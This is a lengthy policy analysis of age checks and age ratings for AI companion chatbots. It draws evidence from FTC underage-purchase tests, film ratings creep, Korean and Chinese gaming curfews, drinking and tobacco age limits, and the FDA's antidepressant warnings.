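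Identity documents collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at an outside supplier might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so the people at risk included adults who were just trying to correct an error.

One reply is to keep the data away from the operator and delete it quickly. ChatGPT users who want to prove their age send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, a separate company, which deletes it within seven days. OpenAI receives a birth date or an estimated age, but not the image. In the example of a million users, suppose 34,000 of the 42,500 wrongly restricted adults verified their age at an even rate over a year. If the checking company deleted images after seven days, it would hold about 650 people's images at any one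 time, rather than all 34,000 by the end of the year. Users still have to trust the company to delete the images.

Predicting age from behaviour spares most people from showing a document, but it requires analysing how everyone uses the service. Users with access to verification can prove their age to OpenAI, which then stops running predictions on their accounts. They must accept one of these intrusions to keep the full version.

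A well-designed system of anonymous proofs answers most of the privacy objection. An organisation that already knows someone's birth date, such as a government office, puts a signed digital credential on their phone. When a chatbot requests proof of age, the phone uses the credential to produce a cryptographic proof that the holder is over 18. The operator learns nothing else about the user, and the issuer never learns which chatbot requested the proof. A 15-year-old can still get in with a parent's unlocked phone, and anonymity makes it harder to notice when many children are using one adult's credential.

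It also does nothing for adults who have no suitable document or phone. Facial age estimation can help them, but its errors affect some groups more than others. In NIST's May 2026 results, an algorithm from the company Entrust had a false negative rate (the share of eligible people wrongly refused) of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Biometric Update describes these as the lowest and second-lowest rates so far, respectively.

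European privacy law limits the age checks an operator can require. Lueks and colleagues conclude that requiring documents would usually be disproportionate for low-risk online services, but that access to adult content can justify a stronger check. German law also gives people a right to use digital services anonymously or under a pseudonym where feasible and reasonable. A checking service may need a parent's permission to process a young child's data, but it has to process the data to find out that the user is a young child.

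An operator can avoid much of the need to check ages by giving everyone the version for minors. SB 1119 allows that, and British data-protection rules offer a similar choice for services that children are likely to use. Adults who use companion apps often want a character that claims to have feelings, so the operator of such an app could make the restricted version the default and check the age only of users who ask for fewer restrictions.

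## Film and game ratings: sales, drift and effects on children

Age checks on chatbots are too new to have much of a record, but Hollywood has rated films since 1968 and the ESRB has rated games since 1994. Researchers have studied whether shops and cinemas follow these ratings, whether the standards stay the same over time and, much less often, whether children end up better off.

### Teenagers sent to buy games

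From 2000 to 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, repeatedly sent 13- to 16-year-olds into shops and cinemas without a parent. In 2003, its testers visited 899 stores and theatres in 39 states. They tried to buy games rated M (for "Mature"), which the ESRB considers suitable for ages 17 and up, and tickets to R-rated films, which under-17s may see only with a parent or another adult. The game and film industries run these rating systems themselves, and no federal law stops a shop from selling an M-rated game to a 13-year-old.

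In 2000, 85% of the teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game succeeded. That share fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in an FTC survey of 406 stores completed in January 2006. In later surveys, the FTC found that it was 20% (FTC, 2008), then 13% in the winter of 2010–11 and again in the spring of 2012 (FTC, 2013).

Other products started with worse results, but most of them improved too. The table shows the share of underage shoppers who managed to buy each one.

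| Product | 2009 | 2010–11 | 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-rated games | 20% | 13% | 13% |
| Tickets to R-rated films | 28% | 33% | 24% |
| R-rated films on DVD | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Unrated versions of R-rated films on DVD | 58% | 47% | 30% |
| Music CDs with an explicit-content label | 72% | 64% | 47% |

Cinema chains varied widely in how often they sold R-rated tickets to teenagers. In 2008, National Amusements sold tickets to 13% of the teenagers who tried to buy them and Kerasotes sold tickets to 80%, though each figure is based on only 15 visits.

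A persistent teenager who tries five shops, with a 13% chance of success at each, has about a 50% chance of getting the game. The tests don't cover teenagers who ask an older brother to buy it, or whose parents buy it for them.

### What changed behind the counter

In 2000, clerks asked about age in only 15% of teenagers' attempts to buy a game, but they did so in 50% of attempts in the survey that ended in 2006. The share of shops that displayed information about ratings rose from 12% to 44%. Clerks at national chains asked about age 55% of the time, compared with 35% at local and regional shops. The national chains sold the game to 35% of the teenagers, while the local and regional shops sold it to 63%.

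The ESRB says it works with a council of retailers on their store policies and sends in its own mystery shoppers twice a year. Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games* reports that a retailers' trade body attributed the 2008 result to the industry's investment in enforcement.

Both groups have an interest in saying so, but the FTC's figures for individual chains support them. In 2008 Best Buy sold M-rated games to 20% of the teenagers and R-rated DVDs to 62%. In 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game, yet sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who asked. Target's clerks were presumably no worse at guessing a 14-year-old's age when the product was a film. The difference probably came from what the company told them to do. (Thirty-seven refusals in a row still leave room for a true sales rate of up to 8%, by the same arithmetic that applies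 to clean chatbot conversations.)

Publicity may also have helped, since the FTC published each chain's results by name. The threat of legislation may have helped too. In 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, it considered the existing rating system sufficient, according to The New Republic's *Violent Video Games and the Supreme Court's Ruling*. Retailers who enforced the ratings were therefore also protecting themselves from a law. Nobody has worked out how much each pressure contributed.

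Dutch law bans selling a film or game to a child below its rated age, but *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) reports that shops generally ignored the limits. American game shops faced no such law, yet by 2012 they mostly followed the age ratings. The tests differed between the two countries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that regular checks can matter more than whether a limit is legally binding.

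### Why downloads are different

The FTC tested places where a clerk could look at the buyer and refuse the sale. An app store can check only the account, where a child may have entered a false birth date or a parent's credit card may be on file.

Shops also enforced ratings that the ESRB had already assigned, whereas most apps carry ratings based on their developers' own answers. A shop has to refuse a customer only once, but a companion operator has to apply its restrictions every time the child uses the account, even on a sister's phone.

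Age ratings should be easier to enforce on downloads in one respect. American retailers took about a decade to change the habits of thousands of clerks, whereas Apple or Google could change a setting on every phone with a single update. But the gap in enforcement between national chains and local shops suggests that small operators with their own websites would remain a problem.

A regulator could repeat the FTC's test with chatbots fairly cheaply. With their parents' consent, teenagers could try to open the adult versions of 50 companion products, stopping as soon as they got in. Repeating the test every year and publishing each operator's results would soon show whether age checks were improving.

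### Ratings that loosen over time

A rating system can protect children less each year, even with excellent compliance, if examiners gradually allow stronger content at each age. Critics of film ratings call this "ratings creep".

In the best-known study, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota of the Harvard School of Public Health compared the official ratings of 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003 with descriptions of the films' content from two independent sources, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. Thompson told the Harvard Gazette (2004) that films had significantly more violence, sex and profanity on average than films with the same rating a decade earlier. According to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, violence and sex increased in films rated PG, which suggests parental guidance. Violence, sex and profanity all increased in PG-13 films, which carry a stronger caution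 for children under 13, and sex and profanity increased in R-rated films.

Jack Valenti, who developed the rating system, called the study "deeply flawed" because it assumed that society's standards had stayed the same. His objection holds if a rating predicts whether today's parents will mind a film, as film ratings mostly do, because such a rating should change when parents do. But if a rating marks the age at which a film stops being harmful, parents' growing tolerance is irrelevant, since 10-year-olds presumably did not become less vulnerable between 1992 and 2003. The stated purpose of the laws on companion chatbots is to prevent harm, so creep would be a more serious fault in ratings based on them.

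The study also assumed that its two sources kept their standards constant. If their reviewers grew stricter over the years, they would have reported more violence in later films that were no more violent than earlier ones.

*The effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's rating system* assessed how explicit the sex and violence were in 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006. It found ratings creep only for violence. Films that would once have been rated R for violence were increasingly rated PG-13, and violence in R-rated films also became more explicit. Explicit sex remained largely confined to R-rated films.

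The change is clearest in gun violence. A team that included Brad Bushman, a psychologist at Ohio State University, sampled 945 films from the 30 most profitable of each year between 1950 and 2012, according to Newsday's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies tripled since 1985, study finds*. Of the 420 released since 1985, the first full year of the PG-13 rating, 94% contained violence. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since that year, and the most popular PG-13 films of 2011 and 2012 contained more of it than R-rated films did, according to Ohio State University's *Gun Use in PG-13 Movies Has More than Tripled Since 1985* (2013). A follow-up by the same researchers, *The continuing rise of gun violence in PG-13 movies, 1985 to 2015*, reports that gun violence had more than doubled in the earlier period and that the rise continued for three more years.

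The definition of a gun included hand-held weapons that fire energy beams, so a battle in space counts the same as a realistic murder. That makes the increase less alarming and helps explain how it happened without anyone breaking the rules. The studios' association says a PG-13 film generally won't have violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent, so a film with two hours of bloodless shooting can qualify.

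The same thing could happen with companions. A board that looked for the worst message would give a mild rating to a character that never says anything extreme but tells a child forty times a day how much it missed them. And if examiners compare each new product with others on the market, they will accept more affection as normal as the products become more affectionate. One safeguard is to keep a set of old conversations and mix them, unlabelled, with new ones each year. If examiners start giving the old conversations lower age ratings than before, their standard has become more lenient.

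### Cutting a film to fit

Studios often have a rating in mind before a film is finished, because a milder rating admits more customers. In 2012 the British distributor of *The Hunger Games* cut or altered seven seconds, partly by digitally removing blood, to get a 12A rating instead of a 15. In the United States, the first three *Die Hard* films were rated R, but the fourth, released in 2007, was rated PG-13. The studio later sold an unrated DVD of it with more blood and swearing.

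A film producer can meet a rating's limits and still sell the material it restricts by releasing an unrated DVD. The FTC warned in 2008 that some unrated DVDs contained material that might have earned an NC-17, the rating that bars children even when a parent is with them. Shops sold unrated DVDs to roughly half of the teenagers the FTC sent to buy them. Some shops treated "unrated" as if it meant "unrestricted". Best Buy sold unrated DVDs to 81% of the teenagers and R-rated ones to 62%. A companion operator could do something similar by submitting a restrained character to the app store and offering a more intimate one on its website.

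Cutting content to reach a target rating is often the main benefit of having ratings, though it can also be a way of cheating. If an operator stops its character from claiming to miss a child because the claim would rule out a 13 rating, the rating has worked before anyone needs to know a child's age.

*Adult film ratings to stop kids lighting up* describes a proposal by anti-smoking campaigners to give an R to films that show smoking. The film industry responds that most of these films already have an R. By its own count, 53% of the 6,174 films it rated from May 2007 to May 2015 contained smoking, and 73% of those had an R or NC-17. That leaves roughly 880 films with smoking that teenagers could see alone. Under the proposed rule, many producers would presumably remove the smoking to keep a PG-13, which would protect even the teenagers who sneak into R-rated films.

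Cutting content to get a lower rating becomes a problem when it removes what raters count but leaves what causes harm. A fight without blood may appeal to a 12-year-old just as much, and so may a companion that stops saying "I have feelings" but is just as affectionate.

### The hidden scenes in San Andreas

Rockstar Games released *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, a game about gang crime, in October 2004 with an M rating. Its developers had disabled an interactive sex scene but left the code on the disc. In June 2005 a Dutch programmer published a modification, known as "Hot Coffee", that switched the scene on.

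The ESRB changed the rating of *San Andreas* to Adults Only the following month. This raised the recommended age by only one year, from 17 to 18, but big American chains don't stock Adults Only games, so they took it off their shelves. Its publisher, Take-Two, had to produce a version without the scene, which got the M rating back. The ESRB told publishers to disclose such locked content in future. Take-Two and Rockstar settled with the FTC in 2006 without paying a fine.

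The episode shows that a rating board can punish a large publisher severely if shops respect its ratings. The ESRB acted within weeks of the modification appearing, but by then the game had already been on sale for almost nine months and had sold millions of copies.

Hidden content is a much bigger problem for rating chatbots than for rating games. *San Andreas* had one locked scene, which someone with programming skills had to unlock. A language model can produce an enormous range of replies that its operator has tried to suppress, and users can sometimes get them just by rephrasing a request. A sensible middle course is for a board to rate what an ordinary tester can obtain with modest effort, and to reopen the rating when a simple way round the filters starts to spread among users. Rating everything a model could possibly say would mean giving every chatbot an 18, while rating only what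 the operator intended would ignore the conversations teenagers actually have.

### Does a high rating attract children?

Critics of age ratings worry that an 18 rating on the box works as an advertisement. Psychologists call this the forbidden-fruit effect. One explanation is reactance, in which people want a forbidden thing more because they feel their freedom is threatened.

Marije Nije Bijvank, Elly Konijn and colleagues tested whether age labels and violence warnings make games more attractive to young people. They had 310 Dutch children and teenagers aged 7 to 17 read one-paragraph descriptions of twelve games, with PEGI's age symbols or warnings about violent content, and say how attractive the games were. The stricter the age label, the more attractive they found the game, Konijn said in Fox News' *Study*. This held for boys and girls, even at 7 and 8. Participants who generally disliked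 obeying rules were especially drawn to games with violence warnings.

Seven of the nine earlier experiments that Gosselt and colleagues list found a forbidden-fruit effect for at least some participants or labels. Gosselt and colleagues suspected that the experiments' design had produced this result. Most had given people a few lines of text and a very prominent label, in some cases in bold capitals between asterisks, and a child who knows almost nothing else about a game has to judge it by its label.

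They therefore used a laptop to show 657 Dutch pupils, aged 9 to 11 or 13 to 15, the actual covers of ten unfamiliar games or DVDs, with the rating symbols in their normal size and position. A computer randomly assigned each pupil to see covers with an age symbol ("all ages", 12 or 16) or none, and with or without symbols for violence, sex and bad language. Each cover appeared for ten seconds, and then the pupil answered four questions about its appeal on a ten-point scale.

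The age symbols made no difference to average appeal, which was 6.00 without a symbol, 6.02 when the pupil was old enough and 6.01 when the pupil was too young. Even the 270 pupils who scored high on both reactance and thrill-seeking showed no effect. Content warnings slightly put off the younger pupils, whose average fell from 6.45 to 6.12. The sample was large enough to almost certainly detect an effect of the average size found in earlier research.

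Gosselt and colleagues concede that some pupils may not have noticed the symbols, although the younger ones' reaction to the warnings suggests that many did. Pupils also answered alone, whereas outside the study teenagers hear from friends which games are off limits. An app store page, with its icon, screenshots and small age rating, resembles the study's covers more than it resembles a paragraph of text. So an 18 rating on a companion's store page probably won't attract many teenagers by itself, but a news story about the government banning a girlfriend app for under-18s might.

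How much an attraction effect matters depends on enforcement. Suppose a strict label makes 120 teenagers try to buy a game instead of 100. If shops refuse 87% of them, about 16 succeed. If shops refuse only 15%, as they did in 2000, 102 succeed, compared with 85 without the extra interest. The attraction effect is therefore a good reason to avoid strict ratings if nobody enforces them, but otherwise a weak one.

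### Parents' limits and children's health

A clerk who refuses to sell a game to a 14-year-old reduces that child's access to it. The refusal reduces exposure only if the child doesn't play the game at a friend's house, and it reduces harm only if playing would have harmed the child. The FTC measured access very well, but there is much less evidence on exposure or harm.

Most of the evidence on exposure concerns parents. Iowa State University's *Video game ratings work, if you use them* (2017) reports research in which parents who used the ratings were able to limit how long their children spent on violent games. This is the result one would hope for from an advisory system, but children whose parents never check the ratings get no benefit.

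A few studies also measured outcomes. *Associations between media parenting practices and early adolescent consumption of R-rated movies* cites one in which parents' restrictions on mature-rated games predicted less fighting and violent behaviour. In another, teenagers whose parents restricted mature-rated media were much less likely to have started drinking, smoking or using illegal drugs.

Parents who forbid R-rated films differ from other parents in many ways. They may also keep no cigarettes in the house, know their children's friends and ask where their children are going. Any of these could explain why their children don't smoke. The study of drinking, smoking and drugs was also cross-sectional (it surveyed everyone once), so some parents may have relaxed their rules because a teenager had already started smoking and stopped listening to them.

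Research on smoking in films has tried harder to deal with such problems. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking*, a critical review, counts ten studies from the United States, Germany and Mexico that followed young people over time. One earlier review considered there to be strong evidence that seeing smoking on screen leads adolescents to start. But a teenager who has seen a lot of smoking in films has usually also seen a lot of sex and violence, and may like risk more than other teenagers do. A study that doesn't account for this can easily attribute to on-screen smoking an effect that has more to do with the viewer. *Movie Smoking and Youth Initiation* therefore gave each film a separate score from 0 to 30 for sex, violence and profanity, multiplied it by how often the young person had seen the film, and measured how much they liked thrills.

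Even if a perfect study showed that smoking scenes do harm, it wouldn't show that an R rating prevents the harm, because that also depends on how many teenagers the rating keeps away and what they watch instead.

No study appears to have compared children's aggression, smoking or mental health before and after a country introduced film or game ratings. General trends can't replace such a study. Youth violence in the United States fell sharply from the mid-1990s, while gun violence in PG-13 films was rising. This makes it hard to believe that such films have a large effect on violence, but other changes could have outweighed a small one.

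PEGI's new rule on loot boxes gives researchers an unusually good chance to run a better study, because the ESRB has no such rule. They could track how much 13- to 15-year-olds in Europe and North America spend on card packs in *EA Sports FC 27* over the next few years, and whether they gamble more later on. Sixteen-year-olds, whom the rule doesn't affect, would provide a comparison within each region.

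### South Korea's midnight curfew

Limits on playing time are less selective than ratings, and researchers have studied their effects more directly. From 2011, South Korea barred children under 16 from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., mainly so that they would sleep. The rule applied to every child, regardless of the game's content or the parents' views.

The Korean online game curfew seems to have achieved very little. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, a study of Korean adolescents, concluded that the curfew had "practically insignificant effects" in reducing their internet use. *A Study on the effect of the policy of online game shutdown* (2014) found that neither the curfew nor a parallel scheme that let parents choose the hours affected how long young people played.

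One likely reason is that the curfew covered so little. Most children under 16 aren't playing at 3 a.m. on a school night, and those who lost an hour after midnight could play an hour earlier. Children also moved to phone games, which the curfew didn't cover. In August 2021 the government said it would abolish the rule because it had no positive effect and was out of date (Bahk, *Korea to lift game curfew for children*). Since 1 January 2022 the only remaining scheme has been the one that lets parents block games for under-18s at hours they choose (Han, 2021, *Shutdown System Abolished from 2022... Only the 'Game Time Selection System' Remains*). The government kept this scheme for the sake of families' freedom, even though the 2014 study had found it no more effective than the curfew.

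### China's hour a day

China went much further. From November 2019, companies had to stop under-18s from playing online games for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

The largest study of these rules, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023), found no sign that they worked. The researchers used anonymous records from Unity, whose software many game developers use, covering 7 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion Chinese accounts in the 11 weeks before and after the first rule took effect. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, 0.77% of accounts played heavily before the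 rule and 0.88% afterwards.

The researchers don't think the rule backfired. The odds of heavy play rose by a factor of 1.14, far below the factor of 2 they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, and Russia, Sweden and Belgium saw larger rises over the same weeks without such a rule. The researchers again found no reduction when they followed 10,000 accounts that played every week. Heavy play also didn't fall after the stricter 2021 rule.

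The data don't include players' ages, a serious gap that Zendle and colleagues acknowledge. Tencent, China's biggest game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in the Unity data, and the rule had stopped all of their heavy play, the share of accounts with heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%. The odds of heavy play had varied by a factor of more than 1.5 in the weeks before the rule, so even a completely successful rule could have had an effect too small to distinguish from normal variation. Tencent's figure dates from after the rule began, so minors' share may have been higher before, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

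Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their result is stronger evidence that heavy gaming in general didn't fall than that minors kept playing as before. The data also come mostly from small developers' games, while Tencent, a large company, says it enforces the limits. If children had moved from large companies' games to small developers' games that didn't check ages, the Unity data would look much as they do. Companion apps also come from a few large companies and many small ones.

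Studies that asked children directly found different results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, surveyed 459 adolescents in rural China three times over a year. Those who scored high for smartphone addiction at the start reported that their play time fell from 3.5 hours a week to 2.6 over the year. The others reported a fall from 2.7 hours to 2.4. Across the whole sample, reported play time fell by about half an hour a week.

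Yang and colleagues credit the policy, but they had no comparison group, and their first questionnaire went out in September 2021, the month the stricter rule took effect, so it isn't a clean baseline. Addiction scores fell steeply in the high-scoring group and hardly changed in the other. One would expect part of this pattern without any policy, because people picked for an extreme score usually score closer to average the next time. Adolescents also had a reason to report less play once most of it was against the rules. Yang and colleagues list several ways around the limits, including using a parent's identity card, having a relative face the camera, and borrowing or buying accounts.

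The most useful evidence comes from Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China*, which estimates the effect of the 2021 rule by comparing changes among the minors it covered with changes among people it didn't. Minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day, a large reduction that suggests the limits constrained many of the children they targeted. Yet Wang found no measurable effect on their study time, grades or health. A separate analysis around the age at which the restriction ends found slightly lower test scores once it was relaxed, so the rule may have helped schoolwork a little.

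Most limits on companion chatbots are unlikely to cut use by as much as an hour a day. If China's experience is a guide, a regulator that measured only time spent would call California's two-hour daily cap a success even if the teenagers it affected were as lonely as before.

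## Age limits and risk classes for drugs, alcohol and tobacco

Governments regulate drugs much more strictly than films or games, and researchers can measure the results better because deaths and poisonings are easier to count than changes in a child's behaviour. Medicines regulators decide which drugs companies may sell, for which conditions and to whom. Separate drug laws sort substances such as heroin and cannabis into classes that largely determine the penalties for having or selling them. Alcohol and tobacco mostly fall outside both systems and have a simple age limit instead.

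### How a medicine reaches a 14-year-old

Suppose a company has a new drug for depression. It tests the drug on animals, then on a small group of volunteers to find a safe dose, then on a few hundred patients, and finally in large trials against a placebo. It sends the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the drug for a particular condition if the benefits outweigh the risks.

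The approval also covers a range of doses and ages. *Safety of antidepressants commonly used in 6–17-year-old children and adolescents* lists only two antidepressants that the FDA has approved for minors, fluoxetine from age 8 and escitalopram from age 12. Those ages largely reflect who took part in the trials, rather than a known age at which the brain starts to tolerate the drug.

The regulator then decides who may supply the drug: any shop, only pharmacists, or only pharmacists filling a doctor's prescription. Doctors use the approved ages as guidance but may prescribe outside them, for example by trying sertraline for a 14-year-old when fluoxetine and escitalopram have failed.

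After a drug goes on sale, doctors, companies and patients report suspected side effects, and the regulator can change the rules. In 2008 the FDA warned that montelukast, an asthma and allergy drug, might be linked to suicidal thoughts. In 2020 the agency added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and restricted the drug's use for hay fever.

Reports alone can be misleading. *Exploring risk signals of association between drugs and suicide*, an analysis of reports from 2004 to 2024, found that montelukast had the most reports among under-18s. But paracetamol and quetiapine, an antipsychotic, were also associated with suicide in every age group. Paracetamol was presumably included because people take it to overdose, and an earlier review had linked quetiapine to a lower risk of suicide.

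### Classes for illicit drugs

British law puts illicit drugs in Class A, B or C, and American law has five schedules based on a drug's potential for abuse and its medical use. Neither system has a stage at which a company proves a benefit, and neither sets an approved age range, so possessing heroin is illegal for adults as well as children.

The classes match expert opinion poorly. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist and former adviser to the British government, founded an independent committee that scored drugs from 0 to 100 on 16 kinds of harm, including death, dependence, crime and damage to families. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* explains that the experts weighted each kind of harm by importance. In the 2010 results, alcohol came first with 72, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Ecstasy, a Class A drug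 like heroin, scored 9. Across all the drugs, there was almost no correlation (0.04) between harm scores and British legal classes.

Alcohol scores high in the ranking partly because so many people drink it, so its score is a poor measure of the risk to one drinker. *Psychopharmacology of Methamphetamine in Relation to the United Kingdom Sentencing Guidance* reports that crack, heroin and methamphetamine came top on harm to users alone, and points out that the ranking's weights are subjective. Some of heroin's harm comes from prohibition, through dirty needles and crime, so a legislator can't use the score to predict what would happen if the law changed.

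The order stays fairly similar when other people do the scoring. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, German addiction specialists' ratings correlated at 0.73 with an earlier European ranking, though the Germans rated alcohol and nicotine as less harmful. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* reports that switching to another panel's weights barely changed the order of 13 substances. Experts who agree could still be making the same mistake.

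Lawmakers could put companion features in the wrong classes too, for instance by being strictest about the features that are easiest to define, and those mistakes could then last for decades.

### What happens on a 21st birthday

Americans can legally buy alcohol at 21. Otherwise, people a month short of that birthday hardly differ, on average, from people a month past it, so a sudden jump in drinking or deaths at 21 is probably due to the law. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

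In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2009) found that at 21, the legal drinking age in the United States, people drank on 21% more days and the death rate rose by 9%. They estimated that a 10% increase in drinking days leads to 4.3% more deaths among young adults. In the 2007 version, they reported that road deaths rose by 14%, deaths from alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related causes by 30%, and suicides by 15%.

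The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, mentions leaving education and starting full-time work as possible complications, but people do these at different ages, so they can't easily explain a jump at exactly 21. DeSimone, in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, repeated the analysis with later data and found only small, statistically insignificant effects on deaths in which alcohol wasn't mentioned, as one would expect if alcohol caused the jump. However, the effect on suicide had shrunk considerably since the financial crisis.

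This is the best evidence that an age limit can prevent deaths, even when many people under the limit drink anyway. It doesn't show that 21 is the right age, because the jump would presumably come at 19 if the limit were 19. Raising the limit by a year saves some lives among people of that age, but it also denies a legal drink to many more who would not have been harmed.

New York's law will create a similar line at 18 for companion features. Researchers could compare hospital admissions for self-harm just before and just after the eighteenth birthday, both in New York and in states without such a law, since other things also change at 18. This method can detect fast effects, such as a crash within hours of the first legal drink, but it would miss slow ones. If a companion gradually replaced a teenager's friends, admissions would not jump at any birthday.

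### Raising the tobacco age

Smoking usually kills people decades after they start, so researchers studying tobacco age limits look at smoking rates instead of deaths. Needham, a town in Massachusetts, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2005. More than 100 localities had done the same by 2015, according to *Beyond Tobacco Prevention*, and a federal law extended the limit to the whole country in December 2019.

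The age limit of 21 for tobacco was partly meant to protect younger teenagers, who often get cigarettes from friends aged 18 to 20. In 2015 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, predicted that a national limit of 21 would eventually mean 25% fewer new smokers at ages 15 to 17 and 15% fewer at ages 18 to 20, according to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access*.

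Estimates of how Tobacco 21 laws affected smoking vary. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* relies on a study of state laws by Hansen and colleagues, in which smoking among 18- to 20-year-olds fell by 34% (95% confidence interval 15% to 53%). In *Expanding the evidence base*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) combined seven estimates from four studies of people aged 11 to 20 and found that the share who smoked was one percentage point lower under the laws. The confidence interval ran from 3 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero.

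Both results could be right. In a group where 3% smoke, a fall of one percentage point means a third fewer smokers, and the sample used by Li and colleagues included 11-year-olds, hardly any of whom smoke. Cigarette sales also fell after the first two state laws, by 13% in California and 18% in Hawaii relative to western states without such a law, according to *A Rapid Evaluation of the US Federal Tobacco 21 (T21) Law*.

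Davies, Bogdanovica and colleagues (2025), in *What is the Relationship Between Raising the Minimum Legal Sales Age*, rated the evidence as moderate in quality for 18- to 20-year-olds and low for 11- to 17-year-olds. Supply from friends can undo some of the benefit. *Geographical distribution and social determinants of Tobacco 21 policy adoption* cites research in which shop inspections reduced the share of young people who bought cigarettes in shops, while supply from friends grew. A companion account is even easier to share than a packet of cigarettes because sharing doesn't use it up.

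Enforcement seems to matter too. Li and colleagues describe an evaluation of state laws that found no overall effect on smoking, but less smoking under laws that licensed retailers and set out penalties. In Needham, youth smoking fell faster than in nearby towns for five years, then the difference faded.

### A warning with an age on it

The American boxed warning on antidepressants is the closest thing to an age rating on a medicine. In 2002 a BBC documentary claimed that paroxetine could lead some people to harm themselves. The FDA asked antidepressant makers for data from their trials in children, and an expert panel at Columbia University classified the reported events without knowing who had taken the drug.

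The combined data covered 24 short trials and more than 4,400 patients. *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* (Dawson and Pies, 2026) reports that suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 4% of patients on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning about the risk to children and adolescents.

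It then examined 372 trials with about 99,000 adults. *Emulating a randomized clinical trial with real-world data* reports that among those aged 18 to 24, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 1.62 times as high on antidepressants (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.71). The risk was lower at older ages. Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* put the difference for young adults at five extra cases per thousand.

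The FDA's advisers voted six to two to extend the warning to people in their mid-20s. They discussed a cut-off at 25 but felt they couldn't be that precise, Patient Care Online reported. The exact line was a matter of judgement, even with hundreds of randomised trials and a risk that declined with age. There are no comparable data on companion features for any age.

The trials also show that a questionnaire can miss a serious harm. In the paediatric trials of paroxetine, reviewers found suicide-related events in 3.4% of patients on the drug and 0.9% of those on a placebo. Yet the depression scales' suicide questions showed no difference between the groups, according to Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) in *Duty to Warn*. Most trial findings about AI companions also come from questionnaires, so researchers should record individual crises as well as average scores.

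### Did the warning backfire?

Some researchers think the warning scared doctors and parents away from a useful treatment. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, studied insurance and medical records from 11 American health plans. They extended the pre-warning trends and compared them with what happened (an interrupted time series). They used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts.

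| Age group | Antidepressant use | Poisonings with psychiatric drugs | Suicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% | No change |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% | No change |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (not significant) | No change |

The percentages are for the second year after the warnings. In absolute terms, the increase among adolescents was about two poisonings per 100,000.

Spielmans and colleagues object that antidepressant use fell by less than one percentage point. This objection is weak because only a little over 2% of adolescents would otherwise have been taking the drugs, so a fall of 0.7 points is nearly a third of them. Their criticism of the poisoning measure is better, because in the American part of the study that Lu and colleagues cited to validate it, a third of such poisonings weren't suicide attempts and the measure missed most real attempts. These flaws wouldn't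 necessarily make the measure jump just after a warning, but when Lu and colleagues counted poisonings with any drug, the increase was smaller among adolescents and disappeared among young adults.

*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 best-designed of 34 studies and concluded that mental health care fell after the warnings, while poisonings and suicides rose. Soumerai also co-wrote the 2014 study. The warnings were supposed to make doctors monitor young patients more closely, but the one study that measured this found no sign that they did.

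The dispute resumed in 2026, when Khan, Arora and Prasad wrote in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, published by the Cato Institute, that suicide among 10- to 14-year-olds had tripled since 2001–2005 and called for the FDA to remove the boxed warning. Three scientists, two of whom had worked on the FDA's analysis of adults, replied in the institute's magazine, *Regulation*, that suicide among girls aged 10 to 14 fell by 46% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, when fewer young people were getting antidepressants. Prescribing had returned to its old level by about 2011, before most of the rise in suicides.

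The reply makes it very hard to blame the boxed warning for a decade of rising suicide, but it doesn't settle whether the warning caused some extra suicide attempts in its first few years. Treatment does seem to have fallen, though the warning may not have been the main reason. News coverage started before the warning, and drug companies cut their spending on promoting antidepressants by about 35% between 2004 and 2006.

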